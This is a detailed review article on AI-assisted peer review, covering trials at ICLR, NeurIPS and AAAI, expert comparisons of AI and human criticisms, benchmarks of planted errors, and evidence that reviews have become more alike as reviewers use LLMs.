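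An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It ran an LLM, Claude Sonnet 3.5, in five roles. Two proposed comments separately, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated the review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

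Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls, so the feedback probably led to about 17 more revisions per 100 reviews. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. But those 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to the system's most receptive users.

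As at ICML, acceptance decisions hardly changed. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be chance. This is less surprising given that Thakkar and colleagues had designed the system to clarify criticisms rather than add new ones. Its comments also rarely pointed out that reviewers had misunderstood the paper, since this required certainty about the mistake and a quotation of the passage that proved it. Most comments were requests for more detail.

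Even so, clarifying a criticism was hard to distinguish from supplying one. One reviewer had complained that a computer vision paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the authors might adapt the method to object detection or segmentation (dividing an image into regions), and what challenges would arise. The reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions that the AI had written.

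This design is appealing mainly because reviewers had read the paper and committed to a view before the AI commented.

NeurIPS set up an experiment for its 2026 conference that comes closer to testing how AI assistance affects judgement itself. It randomly assigns each paper a participant reviews to one of three conditions: no assistance, open-ended use of an LLM with minimal guidance, or use of an LLM with more structured guidance. The same person can therefore review some papers with help and others without. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition.

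The LLM is built into the reviewing website, and the organizers record everything reviewers type and the LLM's answers. They can see who asked it to explain an equation and who asked it for weaknesses, instead of relying on reviewers' memory or an AI detector. The experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, and a reviewer in the unassisted condition could still open ChatGPT in another window. As of early December 2026, NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results.

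### Rules at other venues

Most reviewers work under a single rule, and how much AI use it allows depends heavily on their field. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) surveys the rules of 63 leading conferences in AI and related areas and 48 high-impact medical journals, as of May 2026. Of the conferences, 21% prohibited reviewers from using AI, 51% allowed some uses and 27% had no policy. Of the journals, 58% prohibited it, 38% allowed some uses and one, *Brain*, had no policy. One conference, AAAI, and one journal, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, used AI in their own review processes.

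The contrast is real, but the 28 medical journals with a ban represent fewer than 28 separate decisions, because 12 of them belong to the *Lancet* and *JAMA* families. Among other prominent journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* allows some AI use if reviewers disclose it, and the *BMJ* allows polishing on the same condition.

The two fields' rules also address different risks. Conferences that allow some AI use mostly permit help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, which protects the authors' confidentiality. If a hospital ran an LLM on its own computers, its reviewers could delegate their entire judgement to it with little risk to confidentiality. Even with a public chatbot, a reviewer who pastes in only their own notes may keep most of the paper confidential and still let the chatbot decide which objections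 matter.

Even specialists can disagree about what a rule allows. Fichtl and colleagues list ECCV, a leading computer vision conference, among the venues that allow polishing, while Kim and colleagues list its 2026 edition among those that prohibit LLMs altogether.

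## How good AI reviews are

Two studies looked at how well LLMs judge papers, which the ICML trial did not test. In one, the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to every paper in full review and asked authors and committee members what they thought of it. In the other, 45 scientists checked the criticisms in AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals one by one. The results support adding one AI reviewer to a panel but offer little support for replacing the whole panel with AI.

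### The AAAI-26 pilot

When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that no LLM would replace a human reviewer or decide whether to accept a paper. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits.

The conference reviewed papers in two phases. In the first, each paper received an AI review and at least two human reviews, and senior committee members could read all of them when deciding which papers would advance. Authors could reply only if their paper reached the second phase, so they had no chance to correct any false claim, by a person or the AI, that led to rejection in the first.

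*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the system worked through a paper in steps. Software first converted the PDF into text with markup for equations and tables, because the LLM had misread both in early tests. The LLM then assessed the paper in five stages:

- Story: whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together.
- Presentation: whether a researcher could follow the paper.
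- Evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics supported the claims.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables were right.
- Significance: how the paper compared with published work, which the LLM looked up on the web.

At each stage, the LLM had the results of the earlier ones. In the evaluations and correctness stages, it could also run Python code to test a calculation. The LLM then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and revised it. A second LLM screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive remarks or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

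According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the developers had tested the workflow on papers written to contain mathematical or logical errors, and on inputs designed to manipulate it. They also checked for invented references, a well-known problem with LLMs. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, they found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

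### Liking a review and checking it

The organizers collected 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones, each covering a single review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews did better than human ones on six of the nine criteria that applied to both. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

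Overall, 53.9% of AAAI respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But people can like a review that is wrong, because a detailed criticism of a proof may look just as convincing when the proof is sound. The survey did not require anyone to check. Authors can often spot a misreading of their own paper, but if they and the review both missed an error, they will probably rate the review as thorough. The ratings also call for caution because evaluators in the NeurIPS experiment preferred padded reviews, and AAAI respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

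The results also depend on who responded. Participation was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers. All respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. The AI reviews also carried no score, so authors had less reason to resent them than a human review that recommended rejection. This may partly explain why authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

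The committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. It is unknown whether the AI reviews changed the conference's decisions, because every paper received one, which left no control group.

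The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a follow-up at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, that covers the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their usefulness. The follow-up also uses a questionnaire, and no results appear to be public yet.

### Planted weaknesses

The AAAI system's developers tested it much as the *BMJ* trial had tested human reviewers. They had an LLM plant 783 weaknesses, one at a time, in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They then reviewed each altered paper twice, once with a single prompt and once with the full system, and another LLM judged whether each review had identified the planted weakness. The single prompt caught 42.9% of the weaknesses and the full system caught 63.9%.

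| Type of weakness | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system | Sampled weaknesses that both human checkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

For the last column, two people judged whether a reviewer should raise each of 35 of the planted weaknesses. Both said yes to only 22. The system's low scores on presentation and significance may therefore be partly due to the benchmark, since a good reviewer would leave out trivial points. But the system also dropped some weaknesses it had found. Its significance stage caught 53% of the significance weaknesses, and some of those were left out of the final review.

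Human reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found less than a third of the planted errors in the first test paper. The AAAI test used different errors, a different way of planting them and papers from a different field, so the results don't show that the AAAI system is twice as good as human reviewers. No one gave the altered AAAI papers to human reviewers.

Newer models do somewhat better on a similar test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% when used with OpenAIReview, which was the best combination. OpenAIReview, a system from a University of Chicago lab rather than OpenAI, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. This helps most with reasoning errors, where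 the contradiction may be several pages away.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran OpenAIReview with five other models. Together, the six models caught 83.3% of the errors, which they take as a sign that the models complement each other. But all six missed the other 16.7%. If the models had missed errors independently, their individual rates imply that all six would have missed less than 1%. Some of the missed errors may be hard for anyone to find, or hardly worth finding, but a conference that ran six models and multiplied their miss rates would greatly underestimate how many errors all six would miss.

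Tests with planted errors also favor AI reviewers, because they count the errors a review catches and ignore its false alarms. This gives a review with 40 criticisms an advantage over one with four. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike. Most of the users' complaints were about false alarms and nitpicking, much like the complaints at AAAI.

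The number of comments an AI reviewer makes can still indicate a paper's quality. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker of two ICLR or NeurIPS papers 83% of the time. But the two papers were far apart in quality, for example a highly cited paper and a rejected one that never appeared elsewhere, while human committees mostly need help with the papers in between.

### Feedback before submission

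False alarms do less harm when only the author sees them. In January 2026, before the ICML deadline, authors could send their papers to Google's Gemini-based Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) and get comments in about half an hour. No reviewer or area chair saw the comments. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that the tool handled about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey afterwards. Of the respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those whose papers included experiments, 31% said it had prompted them to run new ones.

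The tool's developers and the conference's chairs published these reports from satisfied users, and some of the new experiments may have been unnecessary. But the reports are better evidence than ratings of how thorough a review seemed, because an author who spends an hour repairing a proof has at least looked at the proof. Giving feedback to authors is probably the safest use of an AI reviewer, because they know the paper best and can ignore criticism that is wrong.

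An author who has fixed everything PAT can find will submit a paper whose remaining flaws are mostly ones PAT misses. If the conference then reviewed the paper with the same system, the area chair would learn very little from a clean report.

### Scientists rate the criticisms one by one

Kim, Yoon and colleagues came closest to measuring whether AI criticisms are right. They chose 82 papers, most from *Nature Communications*, whose human reviews and pre-review manuscripts were public. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each review the manuscripts. The models worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, read and run the authors' code, and search the web, except for the publishers' sites that hosted the reviews. Forty-five scientists each assessed papers in their own subfield, spending 469 hours in total to rate 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

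They rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, answering no if they had even slight doubt. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism fully positive if it is correct, significant (not just marginally significant) and supported by enough evidence.

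Because of this order, the later percentages leave out criticisms that failed earlier. For example, scientists gave GPT-5.2's criticisms 442 ratings and judged the criticism correct in 384 of them. Of those 384, 354 were rated at least marginally significant, and 345 of the 354 were rated as having enough evidence. Only 259 of the 442 ratings were fully positive, mainly because many criticisms were correct and well supported but not very important.

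The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, so the AI reviews can be compared with both. The table shows averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
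| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer of each paper on the combined measure, and the other two models were statistically tied with that reviewer. All three models were wrong more often than the best reviewer. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong, compared with 8% of the best reviewer's. GPT-5.2 still scored higher because its correct criticisms were more often important.

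Some of that advantage probably comes from the instructions. The prompt limited the models to significant issues, and to five at most. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine criticisms each, including typos and matters of style, which the rating guidelines class as marginal at best. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for AI, but it helps the models on a measure based on the share of criticisms that are good. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The best human review gave an author about twice as many useful criticisms as GPT-5.2's did, but also about three times as many that fell short. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers, compared with about 30% for each of the other two models.

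Experts agreed least on significance, the rating on which GPT-5.2's lead depends. When two scientists independently rated the same criticisms, they gave the same answer 85.8% of the time on correctness and 59.9% on significance. They rated most criticisms as correct, so they would often have agreed on correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic better suited to cases where most answers are the same, which gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The rating sheet also labeled the AI reviewers as AI, which could have made the scientists more or less generous.

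All 82 papers eventually passed review, so the study tests whether AI reviewers give useful criticism of publishable work, but not whether they can recognize a paper that nobody should publish. Recognizing such papers is the reviewer's most important job when people rely on a decision without reading the reviews.

### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Kim and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses and six strengths of AI reviewers from the scientists' written comments. The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the details were indeed missing, but that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An expert who knows a field's norms is usually a better judge than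 an LLM applying general standards, but may no longer notice when those norms are flawed.

Another 46 comments were complaints about excessive or out-of-scope demands. In 37, the AI reviewer had claimed that something was missing when it was in the paper. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 said a study of future air quality had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to details being lost when an agent runs out of room and summarizes what it has read. A busy editor could easily believe a criticism like this, because the bias is real and most of the criticism is accurate.

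They say that human reviewers do not share the 16 weaknesses. This is probably too strong, since they sorted only the comments about AI reviewers, and authors have long complained about human reviewers who demand experiments outside a paper's scope.

The AI reviewers' strengths were mostly in work that people find tedious. Scientists praised them for checking statistical assumptions (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). In one case, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in a paper with the authors' software and showed that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long.

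### PeerReview Bench and newer models

All three models in the study have since been superseded. To test later ones without another 469 hours of expert work, Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench from 78 of the papers. It scores an AI reviewer on precision, the share of its criticisms that are fully positive, and recall, the share of the fully positive human criticisms that it also raises. An AI judge rates the criticisms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

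| Model | Fully positive, rated by scientists | Precision, rated by AI | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% | 32% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 94% | 27% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 38% | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 71% | 39% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% | 38% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60% | 14% | 23 |

The newer model in each family scored no better than the older one. That may reflect the five-criticism limit more than the models' ability. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, its F1 rose from 41 to 59 with no loss of precision.

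There is more reason to doubt the AI judge than the models. Scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the AI judge passed 89%. The gap was 22 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and three for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used newly generated reviews, which would explain a small difference but hardly one of 29 points. Kim and colleagues themselves found that AI judges are too lenient on significance and on criticisms full of technical detail, so a benchmark that relies on such a judge can reward a model for sounding like a good reviewer.

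Recall is the share of human reviewers' criticisms that the AI also raised. A recall of 38% is not obviously poor, because one human reviewer raised only about 26% of another's criticisms. Recall also gives no credit for flaws that the humans missed, so an AI reviewer that found five serious flaws that every human had missed, and raised nothing else, would score zero.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the newest work to use PeerReview Bench, trained a small model on reviews of 889 ICLR papers, rewarding it for criticisms that were well founded and threatened one of a paper's main claims. The model outperformed much larger ones on other ICLR papers, and the training also improved its results on PeerReview Bench. Those scores cannot be compared with the ones in the table because *PaperCritic* used an adapted version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 labeled the training data and graded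 most of the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce the kinds of criticism that GPT-5.4 rates highly. However, the gains held up with a different LLM as grader, and in a check of only seven papers, GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

### How much AI reviewers overlap

Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same point. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as similar if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An objection to a figure's missing error bars and an objection to its colors would not count as similar. About 21% of pairs from two different AI models were similar, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

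The sevenfold difference exaggerates the contrast, because the share of similar pairs depends on how many criticisms each review contains. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so two of them form about 18 pairs, of which 21% is nearly four. Human reviews averaged 8.8, so two of them form about 77 pairs, of which 3% is between two and three. Two AI reviews thus had only slightly more similar pairs than two human reviews, but with about half as many criticisms in each review. The 3% is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 compared the criticisms, and after correction for its error rate, the plausible range is 0% to 8% for human pairs and 16% to 25% for AI pairs.

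A fairer comparison is the share of a panel's criticisms that only one of its reviewers made, which was 45% for three human reviewers and 24% for three AI reviewers. So AI reviewers do repeat each other more, but not seven times as much. Some of the repetition may come from the experiment, which gave all three models the same prompt and asked each for the most important problems. Three people told to name their top five concerns might also agree more than usual. These figures don't show how much the reviews that conferences actually receive overlap.

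About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct and 48% as fully positive, which is about one new, fully positive criticism for every two AI reviews. The three models together raised 59% of the fully positive human criticisms, so authors who received only the AI reviews would have missed the other 41%.

### Replacing one reviewer or all three

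Kim and colleagues simulated what happens when AI fills one, two or all three places on a review panel. They used 53 papers that each had three human and three AI reviews, and averaged over every possible combination. Their main measure was the number of fully positive criticisms per paper that no other reviewer on the panel had made.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Made by only one reviewer | Made by only one reviewer and fully positive | Not fully positive |
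|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 11.5 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Replacing one human reviewer with AI did not worsen the result on the main measure and led to three fewer inadequate criticisms. Replacing all three reviewers cut the number of useful, distinct criticisms by more than half.

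AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms much more often than they repeat people's. An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given person's criticisms, and another person raised 26%. So in a panel of three with one AI reviewer, no two reviewers overlap much. With two AI reviewers, one pair overlaps a lot, and with three, all three pairs do. Even together, three AI reviewers made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on 83% of the passages or figures those reviewers had criticized.

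The measure is somewhat unfair to the all-AI panel because it excludes any criticism that two reviewers share. If all three models found the same fatal flaw, the panel would get no credit for it. With repeats included, three AI reviewers produced 7.5 fully positive criticisms per paper and three people produced 11.2. This gap is smaller, and the five-criticism limit accounts for some of it.

To save editors time, Kim and colleagues also tried having GPT-5.4 remove any criticism it didn't rate fully positive. The filter removed half of the useful, distinct criticisms from three human reviewers (from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper) and a third of those from three AI reviewers (from 1.8 to 1.2). An editor who used it would lose much of the diversity that justified keeping people on the panel.

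The best-supported arrangement is therefore two people and one AI reviewer, as long as the people do their own reviewing, which a conference can't assume. Pangram estimated that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. If human reviewers submitted AI-generated reviews at that rate, independently of each other, about 38% of these panels would have at least one additional AI review under a person's name.

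## Do reviewers now raise the same criticisms?

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, but those AI reviews were produced for an experiment. Gusev looked for the same effect in about 510,000 reviews submitted to three machine learning conferences and five journal sources. At ICLR, critique overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews that a detector flagged as LLM text account for much of the rise, but unflagged reviews also became more alike.

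### From reviews to shared problems

Gusev's measurement uses an LLM, GPT-6 Luna, in two steps. First, the LLM reads a single review and lists every problem it raises, copying the reviewer's own words and adding a short paraphrase for each. A problem is anything the authors could answer with one fix or one reply, so a long paragraph may contain several. Second, the LLM compares the lists from all the reviews of a paper, without seeing the reviews themselves, and groups the entries that describe the same problem. The instructions for grouping are strict. A complaint that the paper lacks a comparison with a particular method and a question about why that method is missing count as the same problem, but complaints about two different missing methods count as two.

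Critique overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. If one review raises six problems and another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. Gusev averages this over all pairs of reviews of each paper, then over papers.

Because of the division by the shorter list, overlap could rise just because reviewers raised fewer problems. At ICLR they did not.

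| ICLR | Problems per review | Different problems in three reviews | New problems from a third review | Problems shared by two reviews | Critique overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.87 | 19.44 | 6.11 | 0.42 | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 7.20 | 20.34 | 6.38 | 0.45 | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 7.20 | 19.92 | 6.12 | 0.61 | 12.0% |
| 2027 | 7.31 | 18.98 | 5.46 | 1.10 | 21.3% |

Only the 2026 and 2027 reviews are directly comparable, because they date from the discussion between authors and reviewers, while the earlier ones are final versions. Overlap between reviews nearly doubled from 2026 to 2027, but authors lost less feedback than that suggests. In 2027, a third review still added 5.46 problems on average that the other two had missed, about a tenth fewer than in 2026.

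Overlap also rose at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, and at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025. Among the journals, it rose most between 2019–2023 and 2026 at F1000Research and its sister platforms (by 5.8 percentage points) and at the PLOS journals (by 2.5). It hardly changed at *BMC Medicine* or SciPost.

LLMs did all of this measuring and also wrote the paper, and they could make the same mistakes about what counts as the same problem. In a check against human labels, GPT-6 Luna found 96.7% of the criticisms that people had marked in 218 reviews of *Nature*-family papers. Nobody has labeled which problems match across reviews, so Gusev could check the grouping only against three other LLMs. When each of the four LLMs extracted and grouped the criticisms in a test sample, their estimates of overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%. But all four found a rise at ICLR between 2026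 and 2027, of 7.0 to 9.6 points. Gusev also gave GPT-6 Luna sets in which every review came from a different paper, and it found almost no shared problems in either year. The exact level of overlap is therefore uncertain, but the rise is probably real.

### Reviews flagged as LLM text

The next table groups pairs of ICLR reviews by whether MELD flagged neither, one or both of them. MELD is the detector that responds to both LLM-written and LLM-edited text.

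| Pair of reviews | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 10.8% | 14.5% | 32.1% | 15.1% |
| One flagged | 11.9% | 17.9% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| Both flagged | 14.1% | 27.5% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

The growing number of flagged reviews explains little of the rise by itself. If the overlap for each type of pair had stayed at its 2026 level, the average in 2027 would have been 12.6%. The overlap between two flagged reviews of the same paper increased more, to about twice what it was a year earlier. Reviewers may have moved to newer models that produce more similar reviews, or more of them may be using the same model.

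Differences between papers could explain why flagged pairs overlap more than unflagged ones. A paper with one glaring flaw will draw the same complaint from every reviewer, and reviewers may turn to LLMs more often for some kinds of paper. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs of reviews of the same paper. Flagged pairs overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs at ICLR in 2026 and 2027, and 5.4 points more across the journals.

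The journals' figure comes from a regression that can include papers with only three reviews. The same regression gives 7.7 points for ICLR, so the journals are not necessarily worse affected. ICLR's 4.5-point estimate uses only papers with at least four reviews. Few ICLR 2027 papers had that many, so the estimate probably reflects 2026 better than 2027.

An LLM may also match two criticisms more easily when both are written in the same LLM style. To test this, Gusev had GPT-6 Luna rewrite pairs of human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

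MELD might also flag the writing style of people who tend to make common complaints, whether or not they use an LLM. Such people were reviewing before ChatGPT too, so Gusev took ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. In those years, the "flagged" reviews of a paper overlapped less than the others, or about the same. The gap for 2026 and 2027 was similar with GigaCheck's flags instead of MELD's, at 5.4 points.

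These checks make it likely that LLM use is connected to the gap, but they do not prove that it is the cause. ICLR did not randomly assign reviewers to use LLMs. Reviewers who hand a review to an LLM may know less about the subject, and might have raised only the obvious problems even without one.

Flagged reviews also cannot explain the whole rise. Overlap between two unflagged reviews rose by 3.7 points, and by about as much on papers where MELD flagged no reviews. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take their points from an LLM and write them up in their own words, which no text detector can identify.

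A change in ICLR's review form may also have increased overlap by steering reviewers toward the same main problems. The form asked for strengths and weaknesses in 2026, and for critical strengths and critical weaknesses in 2027. Gusev estimated that a separate field on clarity and novelty in the 2023 form had raised overlap by about one point, but did not test the 2027 wording. The new form cannot explain why flagged reviews overlap more than unflagged reviews of the same paper, since all the reviewers filled in the same form.

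### Similar wording and similar scores

Baumann and colleagues compared whole reviews instead of individual problems. They used a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content and wording get similar embeddings. The similarity of two reviews is a single number, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction.

In one study, AI agents wrote new reviews of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, averaging 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for people. This was partly because the agents reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase from the human reviewers appeared in even 1%.

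The difference was much smaller in the real reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labeled them fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. Real reviewers use various models and prompts, which probably makes their AI-generated reviews more varied than those from an experiment with one prompt. The design of the system also affects how varied the reviews are. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a review diversity of 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating agents, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews.

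Text similarity is weaker evidence than shared problems because it mixes a review's content with its wording. Two reviewers can ask the same stock question about different experiments, or describe one flaw in different words. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), an experiment on AI reviewers that learn from AI reviews, includes the same warning about its own embedding measure. Gusev's embeddings of ICLR reviews show that the similarity of reviews of the same paper had been rising since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap jumped, similarity rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 on a rescaled measure.

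Baumann and colleagues also found that scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human reviewers hardly agree with each other either, so the 0.15 is less bad than it looks. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, calculated that one ICLR 2027 reviewer's rating has a correlation of just 0.20 with the average of the other two. Newer models may already do better. On 99 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, against 0.23 for a third person, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. The 0.49 is more worrying, because it means that a second AI score gives an area chair less information than it seems to.

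Human scores also predicted which papers ICLR 2026 accepted better than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

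This doesn't show that the human scores were closer to the truth. Area chairs saw the scores when they made their decisions, so the AUC partly measures which reviewers they listened to. Most of these papers probably also had more human reviews than AI-generated ones, and an average of three scores is more reliable than a single score.

### What AI reviews criticize

The kinds of problems reviewers raise have changed along with the overlap. In Gusev's data, complaints about clarity fell from 24% of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, and complaints about typos fell from 6% to 1%. Requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests for better statistics from 2% to 7%. Better-written papers may explain some of this, but LLMs also often make the kinds of complaints that have become more common.

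The newest models draw many of their criticisms from appendices. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked two GPT and two Claude models to review papers with long appendices, using a short prompt like one a hurried reviewer might type. They then had the same model identify the section each weakness came from. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of the weaknesses drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024. Most of the 62% also drew on the main text, and only 14% concerned the appendix alone, compared with 4% in human reviews. GPT-5, from 2025, used the appendix much less than its successors did.

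People and LLMs also made different complaints about appendices. Nearly a third of the human complaints were about presentation, such as an objection that the authors had moved important discussion and intuition into Appendix G. Only 2% of the LLMs' complaints were about presentation. They more often compared details, noting for example that the weight of a term in an equation did not match the value in the appendix. Such a mismatch may be a real error. But human reviewers also often questioned the opening pages, where authors argue that their problem is worth solving, and the LLMs almost never did.

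In the reviews that ICLR posted, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix rose from 11.3% for 2026 to 27.6% for 2027. If people still draw on the appendix for 8.4% of their points and LLMs do so for 62%, then LLMs would have supplied about 36% of the weaknesses in the 2027 reviews. This estimate is rough because reviewers use other models too and the samples had appendices of different lengths. Ghosh and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove that LLMs caused the rise. Unlike a text detector, this approach would count points that reviewers took from an LLM and reworded.

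At the management journal *Organization Science*, by contrast, the more AI-written a review was, the more it emphasized theory and the less it emphasized data. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) counted words related to theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods in 10,389 reviews. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual emphasis, so the results don't simply reflect the kind of person who uses an LLM. Fully AI-written reviews differed from human ones by about a quarter of a standard deviation on both theory and data. As a group, mostly AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics.

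Counting words is a crude way to find out what a review is about. The theory list, for example, includes "framework" and "mechanism", which an LLM may use without making a theoretical point. Papers were not detectably more or less likely to be rejected when AI had written more of their reviews, and Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were probably ignoring the AI-written ones. But the margin of error was about 12 percentage points, so AI-written reviews could have had a sizable effect on rejections.

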